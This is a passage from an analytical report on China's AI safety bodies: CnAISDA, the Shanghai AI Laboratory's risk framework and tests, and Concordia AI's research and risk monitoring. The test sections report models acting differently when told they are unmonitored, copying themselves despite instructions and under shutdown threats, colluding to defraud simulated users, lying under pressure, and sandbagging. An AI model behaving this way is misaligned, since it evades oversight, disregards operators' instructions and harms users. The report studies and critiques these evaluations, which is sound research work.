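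The foreign experts' condition did not apply to everyone, since the United States invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institutes. China might have faced a stricter test because of its rivalry with the United States, and Elmgren and Guest suggest that this uncertainty contributed to the delay. Beijing risked copying a Western model to join a Western-led network and then being turned away. China had no institute ready for San Francisco and was not among the network's ten initial members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

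CnAISDA first appeared in public on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan introduced it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The programme covered AI safety but also promoted the technology. Max Tegmark warned about AGI that nobody can control, while the head of an industry ministry laboratory described what AI could do for farms, shops and hospitals.

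### The members and the missing staff

CnAISDA has eight founding members, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts into three types:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

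Most of the members were obvious choices. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* had identified five Chinese bodies as the most promising partners for foreign institutes, and four of them joined, counting Xue's institute as part of Tsinghua. The fifth was TC260, the committee whose safety requirements companies follow when they register an AI service. It did not join, so CnAISDA has no direct link to it.

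CCID is the surprising member, since it had played little part in international discussions of AI and much of its work is supporting industry associations, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might coordinate the network, or represent industrial development alongside members more concerned with safety.

The Beijing and Shanghai bodies that had competed for the national role are not members, though Zeng is among the experts listed on CnAISDA's website. A network let the government use several centres of expertise without choosing one over the others. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

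CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Days before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found a website in English only, with many dead links. It named ten experts but no director. Eight months after the launch, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

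CnAISDA's ties to the government became a little clearer over time. Fu Ying said at the start that it had government support, but no official publicly confirmed this until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng of the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, did so in Shanghai. Sheehan has heard that CnAISDA sits under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a very different kind of organisation. The British figures below come from Singer and colleagues and date from mid-2025.

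| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Tests advanced models, researches safety methods and works with foreign counterparts | Represents China to foreign institutes and advises the government; some members test models themselves |
| Money | £50 million a year | No separate budget that outsiders can find |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff that outsiders can find; its experts work for the member institutions |
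| Legal status | A new organisation inside the government | A network outside the formal government, with state support |

A safety institute can be useful without the power to ban a model. Neither CnAISDA nor the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can block a release. But CAISI can form its own judgement because it has its own experts and agreements with leading companies to test their models, while CnAISDA has to rely on what its members know and choose to share.

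### "Safety" first in English, "development" first in Chinese

The Chinese name puts development before safety, and the English name does the reverse. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to emphasize safety to foreign audiences and development to domestic ones. That is plausible, but the Chinese order also follows a common official pairing of "development and security", and Tsinghua's English report on the launch uses both orders. Some of the difference may just be loose translation.

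The second mismatch is that the English name uses "association" where the Chinese name uses *wangluo* (网络), "network". The founders may have wanted to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The statement that CnAISDA presented in Paris also differs between English and Chinese. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning and does not mention thresholds. A threshold would be a much firmer commitment, because somebody has to decide in advance which test result is too dangerous.

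Both language versions of the statement call for the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is hard to reconcile with the case for open-weight models that Fu made in Paris the same week.

### Why did the state support it?

One explanation for CnAISDA's creation is that China wanted to take part in international discussions. The timing fits, since the Chinese debate became serious as the United States prepared the San Francisco meeting. So do the launch in Paris, the website that Chinese readers were evidently not expected to use, and Xue's statement that CnAISDA would help carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. China usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the UN, so creating a body to meet other safety institutes suggests that it did not want to miss those talks. The government gave up little by creating CnAISDA, because it placed no new duties on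 Chinese companies.

The other explanation is that Chinese leaders were worried about catastrophe. In January 2025, three weeks before the launch, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. In March, China's ambassador in Washington compared AI to Pandora's box. CnAISDA's statement is also unusually direct about extreme risks. When France and India announced their counterparts a month earlier, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

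The government's desire to take part in international discussions explains CnAISDA's design better than a desire to prevent a disaster. If prevention had been the main aim, the government would probably have given CnAISDA people to test models, or at least a duty to report its members' findings. Singer and colleagues also conclude that state support came mainly from the desire to take part internationally, although they believe the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely concerned. Yao and Zeng had been warning about advanced AI well before there was any network to join.

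The government was dealing with AI risks through other channels, so CnAISDA's weakness is less of an indication of how worried the leadership is. On 25 February 2025, two weeks after the Paris launch, the government published a revised national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor. Three days later, a Politburo study session placed AI under public security, together with disaster prevention and food safety. Concordia AI sees both as following from the Third Plenum decision. Neither shows that leaders expect machines to escape human control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (September 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

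### Activities since the launch

CnAISDA's most visible event so far was a three-hour plenary session at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to deal explicitly with AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, which advises a ministry and tests models, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The session also included the release of an updated set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies, which CAICT manages.

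A year later CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting at WAIC with more than 70 participants. They included science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and other countries, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao described three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means people's own thinking gets weaker. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented their work on safety tests and on rating how well organisations manage AI safety.

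The meeting was smaller and less public than the 2025 plenary, but more technical. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards, which might save developers from repeating tests in every market. They also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should play, which CnAISDA had not clearly defined for itself.

CnAISDA has not reported any joint testing with a foreign institute. The known contacts mostly involve individual Chinese organisations. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the British institute's testing software. Organisations can do such work without CnAISDA, although an official introduction might make it easier to arrange.

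The association faces its greatest political obstacles with the United States. American restrictions on BAAI, one of CnAISDA's main members, make technical work with BAAI legally uncertain. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found in June 2026 that American officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

The intergovernmental dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 could give CnAISDA more to do. Asia Society argues that the talks will need technical advice from both CAISI and CnAISDA, but notes that CnAISDA's leading figures have no formal authority to negotiate. It hopes the talks will lead China to concentrate testing in a few member institutions and give them more power. Sheehan recommends the CAC as the American side's counterpart on mandatory testing and considers the NDRC a logical choice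 to lead the Chinese delegation. If the NDRC does oversee CnAISDA, CnAISDA's experts would have a way into the talks, but only as advisers.

China now also has a larger body for AI diplomacy, the World AI Cooperation Organization. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended its signing ceremony in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Governments can join and make decisions in the new organisation, which they cannot do in CnAISDA. CnAISDA is still better suited to technical exchanges with safety institutes in countries that have not joined.

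### Did it gain a role at home?

By December 2026 CnAISDA had no visible domestic functions of its own. It may advise officials privately, as its members certainly do. But Asia Society found in June that the network itself still did not test models, and other bodies were doing work that a national institute might have taken on. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT had invited companies to register for its own safety assessments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in September TC260 had a third version of its risk framework and the CAC drew attention to loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

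That same month, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). More than two years after the Third Plenum, he evidently still thought the system was incomplete. CnAISDA's members could supply many of its technical experts, but the association would need staff, money and a legal mandate to run any part of the system.

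## The Shanghai AI Laboratory

CnAISDA relies on its members for technical work, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the best equipped to do it. The laboratory trains its own large models, tests other developers' models for catastrophic risks and hosts foreign scientists, largely with public money.

### A public laboratory that builds models

The Shanghai government set up the laboratory in July 2020 with two local universities and SenseTime. Its size is hard to establish. *PJLab*, a page in the anonymous online directory LabIndex, puts the laboratory's annual budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan (roughly $700 million to $1.1 billion) and its AI chips at more than 30,000. The page gives no sources and names the wrong director, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

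The laboratory's best-known models are InternLM, which works with text, and InternVL, which also handles images. The *Profile* by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, described state-backed laboratories like this one as frontrunners in advanced AI. That is less true now. The 13 leading models the laboratory chose to test in early 2026 all came from companies.

Zhou Bowen became director in April 2024, after the death of the founding director, Tang Xiao'ou. According to his CV on Tsinghua University's website, he spent 14 years at IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com, then founded an AI startup, Frontis.ai, which he still lists as a current position. He is also a professor at Tsinghua. MERICS describes him as a supporter of both AGI and strong safeguards. At WAIC in July 2024, he called for more safety research and compared AGI to nuclear fusion.

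### The AI-45° Law

At the same conference, Zhou proposed what he calls the AI-45° Law. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, develops the idea. On a graph with an AI system's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis, a 45-degree line represents the two rising together. Zhou argues that the industry is well below that line because companies have spent far more on performance than on safety.

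The "law" is a goal, since nothing forces AI systems to follow the line. Progress towards it is also hard to measure, because capability and safety have no common unit and the angle depends on how someone draws the scales. Equal growth might not be enough either. A model that can help with a biological weapon may need far better safeguards than a slightly less capable model that cannot.

A developer below the line could return to it by improving safety or by holding back capability. Zhou clearly prefers the first. "Safety is not a brake on AI innovation," he told TIME (*Zhou Bowen*, 2026). In the CAC's official magazine in June 2026, he criticised companies for building models first and adding safeguards later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026).

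This message is easier for officials to accept than the call for a ban on superintelligence that Andrew Yao signed. It resembles the official pairing of "development and security", and it lets a laboratory with a mission to advance Chinese AI continue that work. The law itself includes no criterion for when a developer should stop.

### From a threat to a test

The laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025, does include a point at which to stop. Western companies had started publishing similar documents in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). In the Chinese version, a tester goes from a threat to a decision in four steps:

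1. Choose an outcome that nobody should accept, such as an AI system causing real-world destruction through cyberattacks. This is the red line.
2. Work out how it could happen. The tester asks where someone would use the model and with what resources (the environment), who or what would cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model would have to be able to do (the capability).
3. Choose a test of that capability and a score that should trigger a warning. This is the yellow line.
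4. Test the model and put it in a zone. A green model can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red one, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is lower.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied this method to 18 models that same month. One of its biological tests illustrates the steps.

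The threat is that a model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. Its users could range from a group with hundreds of researchers to a novice working at home. Biological experiments often fail, and finding out why usually takes experience, so the relevant test is whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, using the British institute's Inspect software. In one test, the model had to find an error that the designers had planted in a procedure. Human experts found 38.4 per cent of these errors. The other test used multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting experiments, and experts got 79 per cent right.

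The testers averaged the two error rates to get a safety score, so a model that makes more mistakes counts as safer. The experts' error rates were 61.6 per cent on the first test and 21 per cent on the second. Their average, 41.3 per cent, became the yellow line, and any model with a lower average would cross it.

OpenAI's o4-mini came closest. It was right 45.1 per cent of the time on the first test and 64.8 per cent on the second, and its average error rate of about 45 per cent kept it in the green zone. It had beaten the experts at finding planted errors, but its weaker performance on the multiple-choice questions raised its average error rate.

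The testers also acknowledged that they had not tried hard to get the best performance from each model, and that with more effort some might already be over the line. A four-point margin is not reassuring, because a determined attacker would try harder. The laboratory was suitably cautious in its overall verdict on biology and chemistry, saying it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

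### Results for 18 models

Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The others came from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. The verdicts below come from the laboratory's summary.

| Risk area | What the testers did | Notable results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Set 40 hacking puzzles and a series of simulated attacks | The best model solved 25% of the puzzles; none completed a full attack across several linked machines | Green |
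| Biology and chemistry | Tested laboratory skills, dangerous knowledge and refusals | All 18 beat experts on a quiz about hazardous biology | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion | Had models try to change the opinions of 8,913 people, and of other models | Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 63.1% of its conversations with people | Mostly yellow |
| Deception | Pressed models to lie, or told them to do badly on a test | Honesty under pressure ranged from 45% (DeepSeek-V3) to 94% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | Mostly green, some yellow |
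| Uncontrolled AI research | Compared models' behaviour when they were told they were monitored and when they were told they were not | DeepSeek-R1 gave in to 13% of attempts to get harmful answers when "monitored" and 35% when not | Green |
| Self-replication | Put models in charge of an overloaded cloud service | Qwen-2.5-72B made more copies of itself than it needed in all ten runs | Mostly green, some yellow |
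| Collusion | Had ten AI agents try to defraud 100 simulated users | DeepSeek-R1's agents defrauded 41% of them, but only 17% when they could not cooperate | None |

The refusal tests produced some of the widest gaps between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6 per cent of one set of dangerous biology requests, while DeepSeek-V3 refused only 12.8 per cent. Both models had extensive knowledge of hazardous biology, so the difference was mainly in their safeguards.

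Some of the summary's conclusions do not match the detailed results. According to the summary, no model crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, but the detailed section puts DeepSeek-R1 over it. The laboratory seems to have given more weight to a second test, in which models judged the safety of their own answers and showed no such problem. Both tests measured whether models behave better when they believe someone is watching, and neither involved a model doing AI research.

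On self-replication, the summary puts most models in the green zone, while the detailed section concludes that AI agents in general "currently occupy a yellow zone". On persuasion, the summary bases its yellow verdict on the models' influence over people, but only one of the nine models with results for human participants passed the 60 per cent line. Most of the high scores came from models persuading another model, which was much easier than persuading people.

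The laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line. This finding is weak because the laboratory also wrote that its methods could not properly assess the red line in five of the seven areas, and it set no threshold for collusion.

### Weak points in the tests

The self-replication test used quite an ordinary task, although it sounds the most alarming. The model had to keep an online service running under heavy demand, using a manual and the usual tools for adding copies of the service. A human engineer would probably have added copies too. With the closed models, the new copies still called the company's model over the internet, so no model stole its own weights or escaped.

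In a more informative variation on the test, the testers told four of the models not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in 20 per cent of runs, down from 90 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B still copied itself in 90 per cent of runs, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in every run. The laboratory nevertheless called Claude 4 Sonnet's risk minimal because it never made more copies than it needed. That rating seems generous for a model that had ignored a direct instruction.

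The testers then threatened to shut down and replace any model that failed. The rate for o4-mini rose from 20 to 30 per cent, which the laboratory took as a sign that the model was more willing to break rules under "survival pressure". If this test had ten runs, as the main test did, the increase came from a single run.

The test for "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability, has a more basic problem, because the testers told each model what score to aim for and checked whether it hit the target. A model that did so was following instructions, which is little evidence of whether it would hide an ability on its own initiative. The scoring formula as printed also cannot give a result below about 0.85, yet the text describes two models as close to the yellow line at 0.4, so either the formula or the text must be wrong.

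Knowledge tests may overstate the danger. The laboratory pointed to earlier studies in which models that scored well on a weapons-knowledge quiz gave people no significant help beyond what they could find online. Weak prompting, however, makes models look safer than they are. The results do not show which error is larger, and the laboratory called its yellow lines preliminary.

The tests are also old by the standards of AI, so a green result for a model from mid-2025 is very weak evidence about the far more capable models available now. In the laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They added 17 cyberattack scenarios and found that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much more persuasive than earlier ones. They also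 found that a model could become dishonest across different subjects when as little as 1 to 5 per cent of its additional training data was bad.

The update includes possible remedies, which a developer with a yellow model would need. One training method reduced shifts of opinion by up to 62 per cent, though it seems to protect models, rather than people, from being persuaded. Reminding AI agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Liu and colleagues did not update the biological and chemical tests, even though the laboratory had been least sure that models were safe in this area.

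### A host for foreign scientists

In July 2025 the laboratory co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai with Yao's Qi Zhi Institute and the Safe AI Forum. The foreign guests included Geoffrey Hinton. The participants asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deployment and called for red lines that countries could verify. The laboratory's own tests from that month show how difficult such verification is. If a well-funded laboratory cannot yet measure whether models it can examine freely have crossed a red line, a government will struggle to check whether a rival has crossed one.

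Zhou also helps steer the Singapore Consensus and now chairs a working group on AI at TC260. His researchers presented their safety tests at CnAISDA's closed WAIC meeting in 2026. Zhou told TIME that China and the United States do not need identical governance systems as long as they share testing methods and report incidents promptly.

Foreign visitors can meet excellent safety researchers at Tsinghua, but at the Shanghai AI Laboratory they can also talk to the people who train large models and ask what a safeguard costs or why it failed. The laboratory can pay for experiments that few university groups could afford, such as conversations with almost 9,000 people. It already uses British testing software, so a foreign institute could repeat many of its tests and compare the results directly. MERICS argued that Europe should engage with the laboratory because the EU's AI Office lacks the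 same depth of technical expertise.

It is less clear how much foreign institutions have used the laboratory's work. Zhou's Tsinghua web page describes the 2025 report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name them.

### Builder, tester and servant of the state

The laboratory has a conflict of interest because it builds models and also grades those of its competitors. Neither version of its tests includes the laboratory's own InternLM or InternVL models. Tsinghua University lists Zhou, the scientific director of the 2025 report, as the leader of the InternVL team.

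The laboratory may have left out its own model, InternLM, simply because it wanted to test leading models and InternLM did not qualify. But the 2025 tests included some small and fairly weak models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to cover a range of sizes, so InternLM would have fitted in well enough.

The results show no sign of favouring China. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models did worst on several tests, while Anthropic's were the most honest and among the best at refusing dangerous biology requests. A laboratory that wanted to protect China's most successful AI companies would hardly have published these results. A sceptic could say that Alibaba's open models compete with the laboratory's own, so the laboratory had reason to welcome their poor scores. The scores alone are not enough to settle that question, but others can download the open models and check the results.

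The state's influence is harder to judge. Shanghai pays for much of the laboratory's work, and Zhou receives a special allowance from the State Council, according to TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*. Officials have little reason to object to a finding that a chatbot helps with fraud, but they might well object to one that exposed a weakness in a system the government uses, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

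Organizations outside China also commonly both develop AI and assess its safety. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American model-testing group METR, lists 12 developers with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each helps decide whether its own products are too dangerous to release, which is a more direct conflict of interest than evaluating a competitor's. The Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on risk thresholds, is an association of AI companies. The British AI Security Institute is a clearer comparison because it is part of the government but does not sell or release competing models.

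A company that tests its own model can delay the release in response to the results, but the Shanghai laboratory cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek do so. It also has not shown how it applies the yellow and red zones to its own releases. None of the 12 developers on METR's list is Chinese, though the Chinese developer Z.AI has since helped to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

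The laboratory could address much of the criticism by running the same tests on its own models and publishing the scores. Letting a foreign institute run the tests would be better still. InternVL is open, so an institute could start without an invitation.

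## Concordia AI

Concordia AI, a privately run organisation in Beijing, wrote the risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it is better known abroad for explaining Chinese AI safety. It publishes reports in English, brings Chinese and foreign experts together, and tests Chinese and foreign models. Most foreign officials and researchers cannot read Chinese papers, speeches and draft standards, so they depend heavily on what Concordia AI chooses to report.

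### The founder, the company and the money

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a conference biography from Singapore. An older biography, GovAI's *Brian Tse*, calls his organisation Concordia Consulting and mentions that he wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. He was also advising AI authors on publishing in China, so some of his early work brought Western ideas to Chinese readers. Neither biography gives a founding date.

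In the May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI described itself as a "certified" social enterprise (a business with a public purpose) and as the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. It did not name the certifying body.

On the same edition's conflicts of interest page, Concordia AI wrote that it has no affiliation with any government or political group and takes no money from them. It had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of this work was connected with the report. The page does not name the companies, give any amounts or mention whether Concordia AI also receives grants or donations, so readers cannot tell from it who pays for most of the organization's work.

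Independent safety groups in China have few ways to support themselves other than consulting. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites the writer Nick Corvino, who argues that such work attracts little philanthropy and that independent researchers have "basically no money". Chinese law also restricts how foreign nonprofits can pay for activities in the country. Relying on consulting is understandable, but it makes it important to know who the clients are.

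Concordia AI did not publish a headcount in its 2024 report, but some of its staff are well known to foreign participants in AI safety meetings. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international work, previously worked with Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar of international relations at Peking University, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote most of the newsletter's 2026 issues. In January 2026, the organisation held an event in Singapore with support from a Singaporean government agency, according to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*.

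### Counting Chinese safety research

The newsletter, AI Safety in China, started in 2023 and had more than 700 subscribers by May 2024. Issue 31 came out on 29 October 2026. Concordia AI's archive shows that the autumn issues covered government policy as well as ByteDance's new safety department and efforts to stop the Kimi models from helping with cyberattacks. Without the newsletter, few of these company decisions would reach readers who don't know Chinese.

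The larger *State of AI Safety in China* reports count research papers and the groups that produce them. The 2026 figures below come from EconoTimes' account of the July edition.

| Period | Chinese papers on frontier AI safety | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 a month on average | 13 |
| The following six months | Nearly 15 a month on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – |
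| April 2026 | 57 | 28, of which 20 at universities |

The first two rows are averages and the last two are single months, so the table shows a steep rise but not an exact growth rate. The number of groups fell in 2024 only because Concordia AI raised its standard for including them. To be counted, a group now needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three relevant papers.

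Concordia AI's criteria also affect the results. In 2024 it counted only papers that dealt with large models or AI for science and had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It left out safety research on smaller models, which partly explains why interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, looked so rare, since researchers often do it on small models. Concordia AI also used "Chinese" loosely. The 11 groups included Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States.

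Some of the rise probably reflects the growth of AI research generally, and a count gives minor and important papers equal weight. More research also does not necessarily make products safer. The 2024 edition found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had described how they prevented harmful content, but had not reported tests for more extreme risks. It called companies' internal ethics practices "largely a black box". Ant Group claimed that almost 20 per cent of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, but Concordia AI noted that nobody could currently verify this.

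The 2026 edition identifies the same institutions as before. Most of the key groups are still at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory alone co-authored about one paper in ten.

### The forums at WAIC

Concordia AI has hosted an AI safety forum at WAIC every year since 2024. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the first on 5 July 2024, and the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Concordia AI's account (2024) shows that they disagreed more than their joint statements suggest.

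Researchers from Berkeley, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory agreed that current alignment methods could not ensure that models were safe. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Dawn Song of Berkeley wanted to detect early when an AI agent, a system that acts by itself, starts to seek power as a step towards its assigned goal.

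They differed on what to do about it. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported spending a third of AI research and development on safety, far more than Zhang Ya-Qin's 10 per cent. Zhang Linghan, who was leading work on one of the draft AI laws, criticised regulating AI by level of risk. She called China a "leading follower" and thought its rules therefore had to help the technology grow as well as settle legal liability for harm. Wei Kai of CAICT supported using outside testers, arguing that they provide a public good and can lower companies' safety costs.

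The forum also covered diplomacy, two months after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. Xue and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, acknowledged that the two governments might have expected different things from their dialogue. Matt Sheehan proposed "safety in parallel", in which experts would exchange good practices first and leaders might reach an agreement later. Zeng preferred a central AI office at the UN. Sheehan's plan would require less of governments, but each country could ignore what it learned.

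The 2025 forum took place at the same conference as CnAISDA's plenary session. Concordia AI named its July 2026 event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. Bengio, Xue and Zhou Bowen took part again, along with the American scholar Alondra Nelson and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. One of the main subjects was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Yang had raised this in 2024 as a worry about future systems. The participants also discussed open-weight models.

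Unlike the IDAIS meetings, these forums are public. Speakers know that officials and employers may be listening, which probably makes them more careful. But Concordia AI put recordings of all the 2024 speeches online, so anyone who understands the speakers can check its summaries.

### A risk index for AI models

The third part of the work is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It tracks successive models so that readers can see trends, whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of July 2025 covered a fixed set of models at one time.

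The platform reports capability scores, safety scores and a risk index for each of the four areas. The index rises with capability and falls with safety. If two models know equally much about dangerous pathogens but only one reliably refuses to help an attacker, the one that refuses should have the lower risk. An index can therefore be low because a model is well protected or because it is not very capable, and readers need the two underlying scores to tell which.

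*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over the year it covered, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. This measure is a running maximum, so it can never fall. If three successive models scored 40, 55 and 45, it would rise from 40 to 55 and stay there, although the newest model was safer than the one before. It is useful for judging how dangerous the worst available model is, especially if people can still download that model, but of little use for judging whether developers are improving.

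OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. Cyber risk peaked early and then declined for three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen.

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The difference is plausible because a developer can collect dangerous requests, train a model to refuse them and count the refusals, whereas tests may not reveal deception, which makes it harder to train away. Companies also have an immediate reason to prevent misuse that could embarrass them, but loss of control still looks remote to many.

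Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This need not contradict the May report, since safeguards can improve more slowly than capabilities. But the increase coincided with a new version of the platform, so changes to the tests could account for part of it, which makes its size less certain than its direction.

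Some foreigners already use the platform to compare countries. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, used the platform's scores for 47 models in *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of his trip. He concluded that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but that the gap between the countries largely disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded.

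### Many readers, one interpreter

Labenz had another source that agreed with Concordia AI's ranking, but many foreigners probably have no other source. After its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in 2023, Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Tse also gave the report to other participants at the Bletchley summit. If several of these organisations later describe Chinese AI safety in the same way, they may be repeating Concordia AI's account rather than confirming it.

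The briefings now reach the people who build frontier models. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Ng told Politico that American researchers most wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, as Maxwell (2026) recounts in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*. A misleading answer could affect how fast an American company thinks it has to develop AI.

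Concordia AI's 2024 report was about extreme risks from non-military AI. It excluded autonomous weapons and most of AI security, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. This scope is reasonable and the report states it openly, but someone who reads nothing else could easily overestimate how much of China's work on AI *anquan* concerns catastrophe.

Concordia AI's 2024 report describes TC260's document on generative AI as focused mainly on "content security", and lists its checks on training data and model outputs. The slides on that document do not mention censorship. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research that found that, in practice, Chinese safety frameworks treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a content security risk. Concordia AI used the official term accurately, but a foreign engineer might take it to mean blocking hate speech or bomb-making instructions.

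Ng made a similar choice when she told a foreign audience about the Third Plenum decision of July 2024. She said the leadership had proposed oversight to ensure the "safety" of AI, which is only one of the meanings of *anquan*. She mentioned the link to national security, but called the decision "one of the strongest public signals we've seen" of high-level concern about AI safety, a reading that depends a good deal on that translation.

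Emphasis can also make a scientist seem more worried than he is. Concordia AI's 2024 report highlighted two newspaper articles in which Wen Gao warned that AGI could lead to human extinction. The articles were worth reporting because both newspapers belong to Party bodies. That July, Gao told WAIC that AGI was a distant possibility. Concordia AI's summary of his speech at its forum lists the dangers he described but gives no timeline. He may have called AGI distant elsewhere at the conference, but readers need that remark to judge how urgent he thinks the problem is.

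Readers can check Concordia AI's coverage against that of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI. Both covered what was almost certainly the same November 2025 report by CAICT. Concordia's AI Safety in China highlighted the section on loss of control, a risk CAICT acknowledged but gave medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Ding's summary in ChinAI focused on the tests, in which CAICT had found high risks in Chinese models, though it had made most of the results anonymous.

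The two accounts are compatible, and Concordia AI also reported CAICT's finding that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. But Concordia AI's readers learn how a state think tank ranks a risk that worries many foreign scientists, while Ding's readers learn that the public cannot find out which companies did badly. Ding's title, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, also keeps both meanings of *anquan*, but the newsletter called the report an "AI safety report".

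### How independent can it be?

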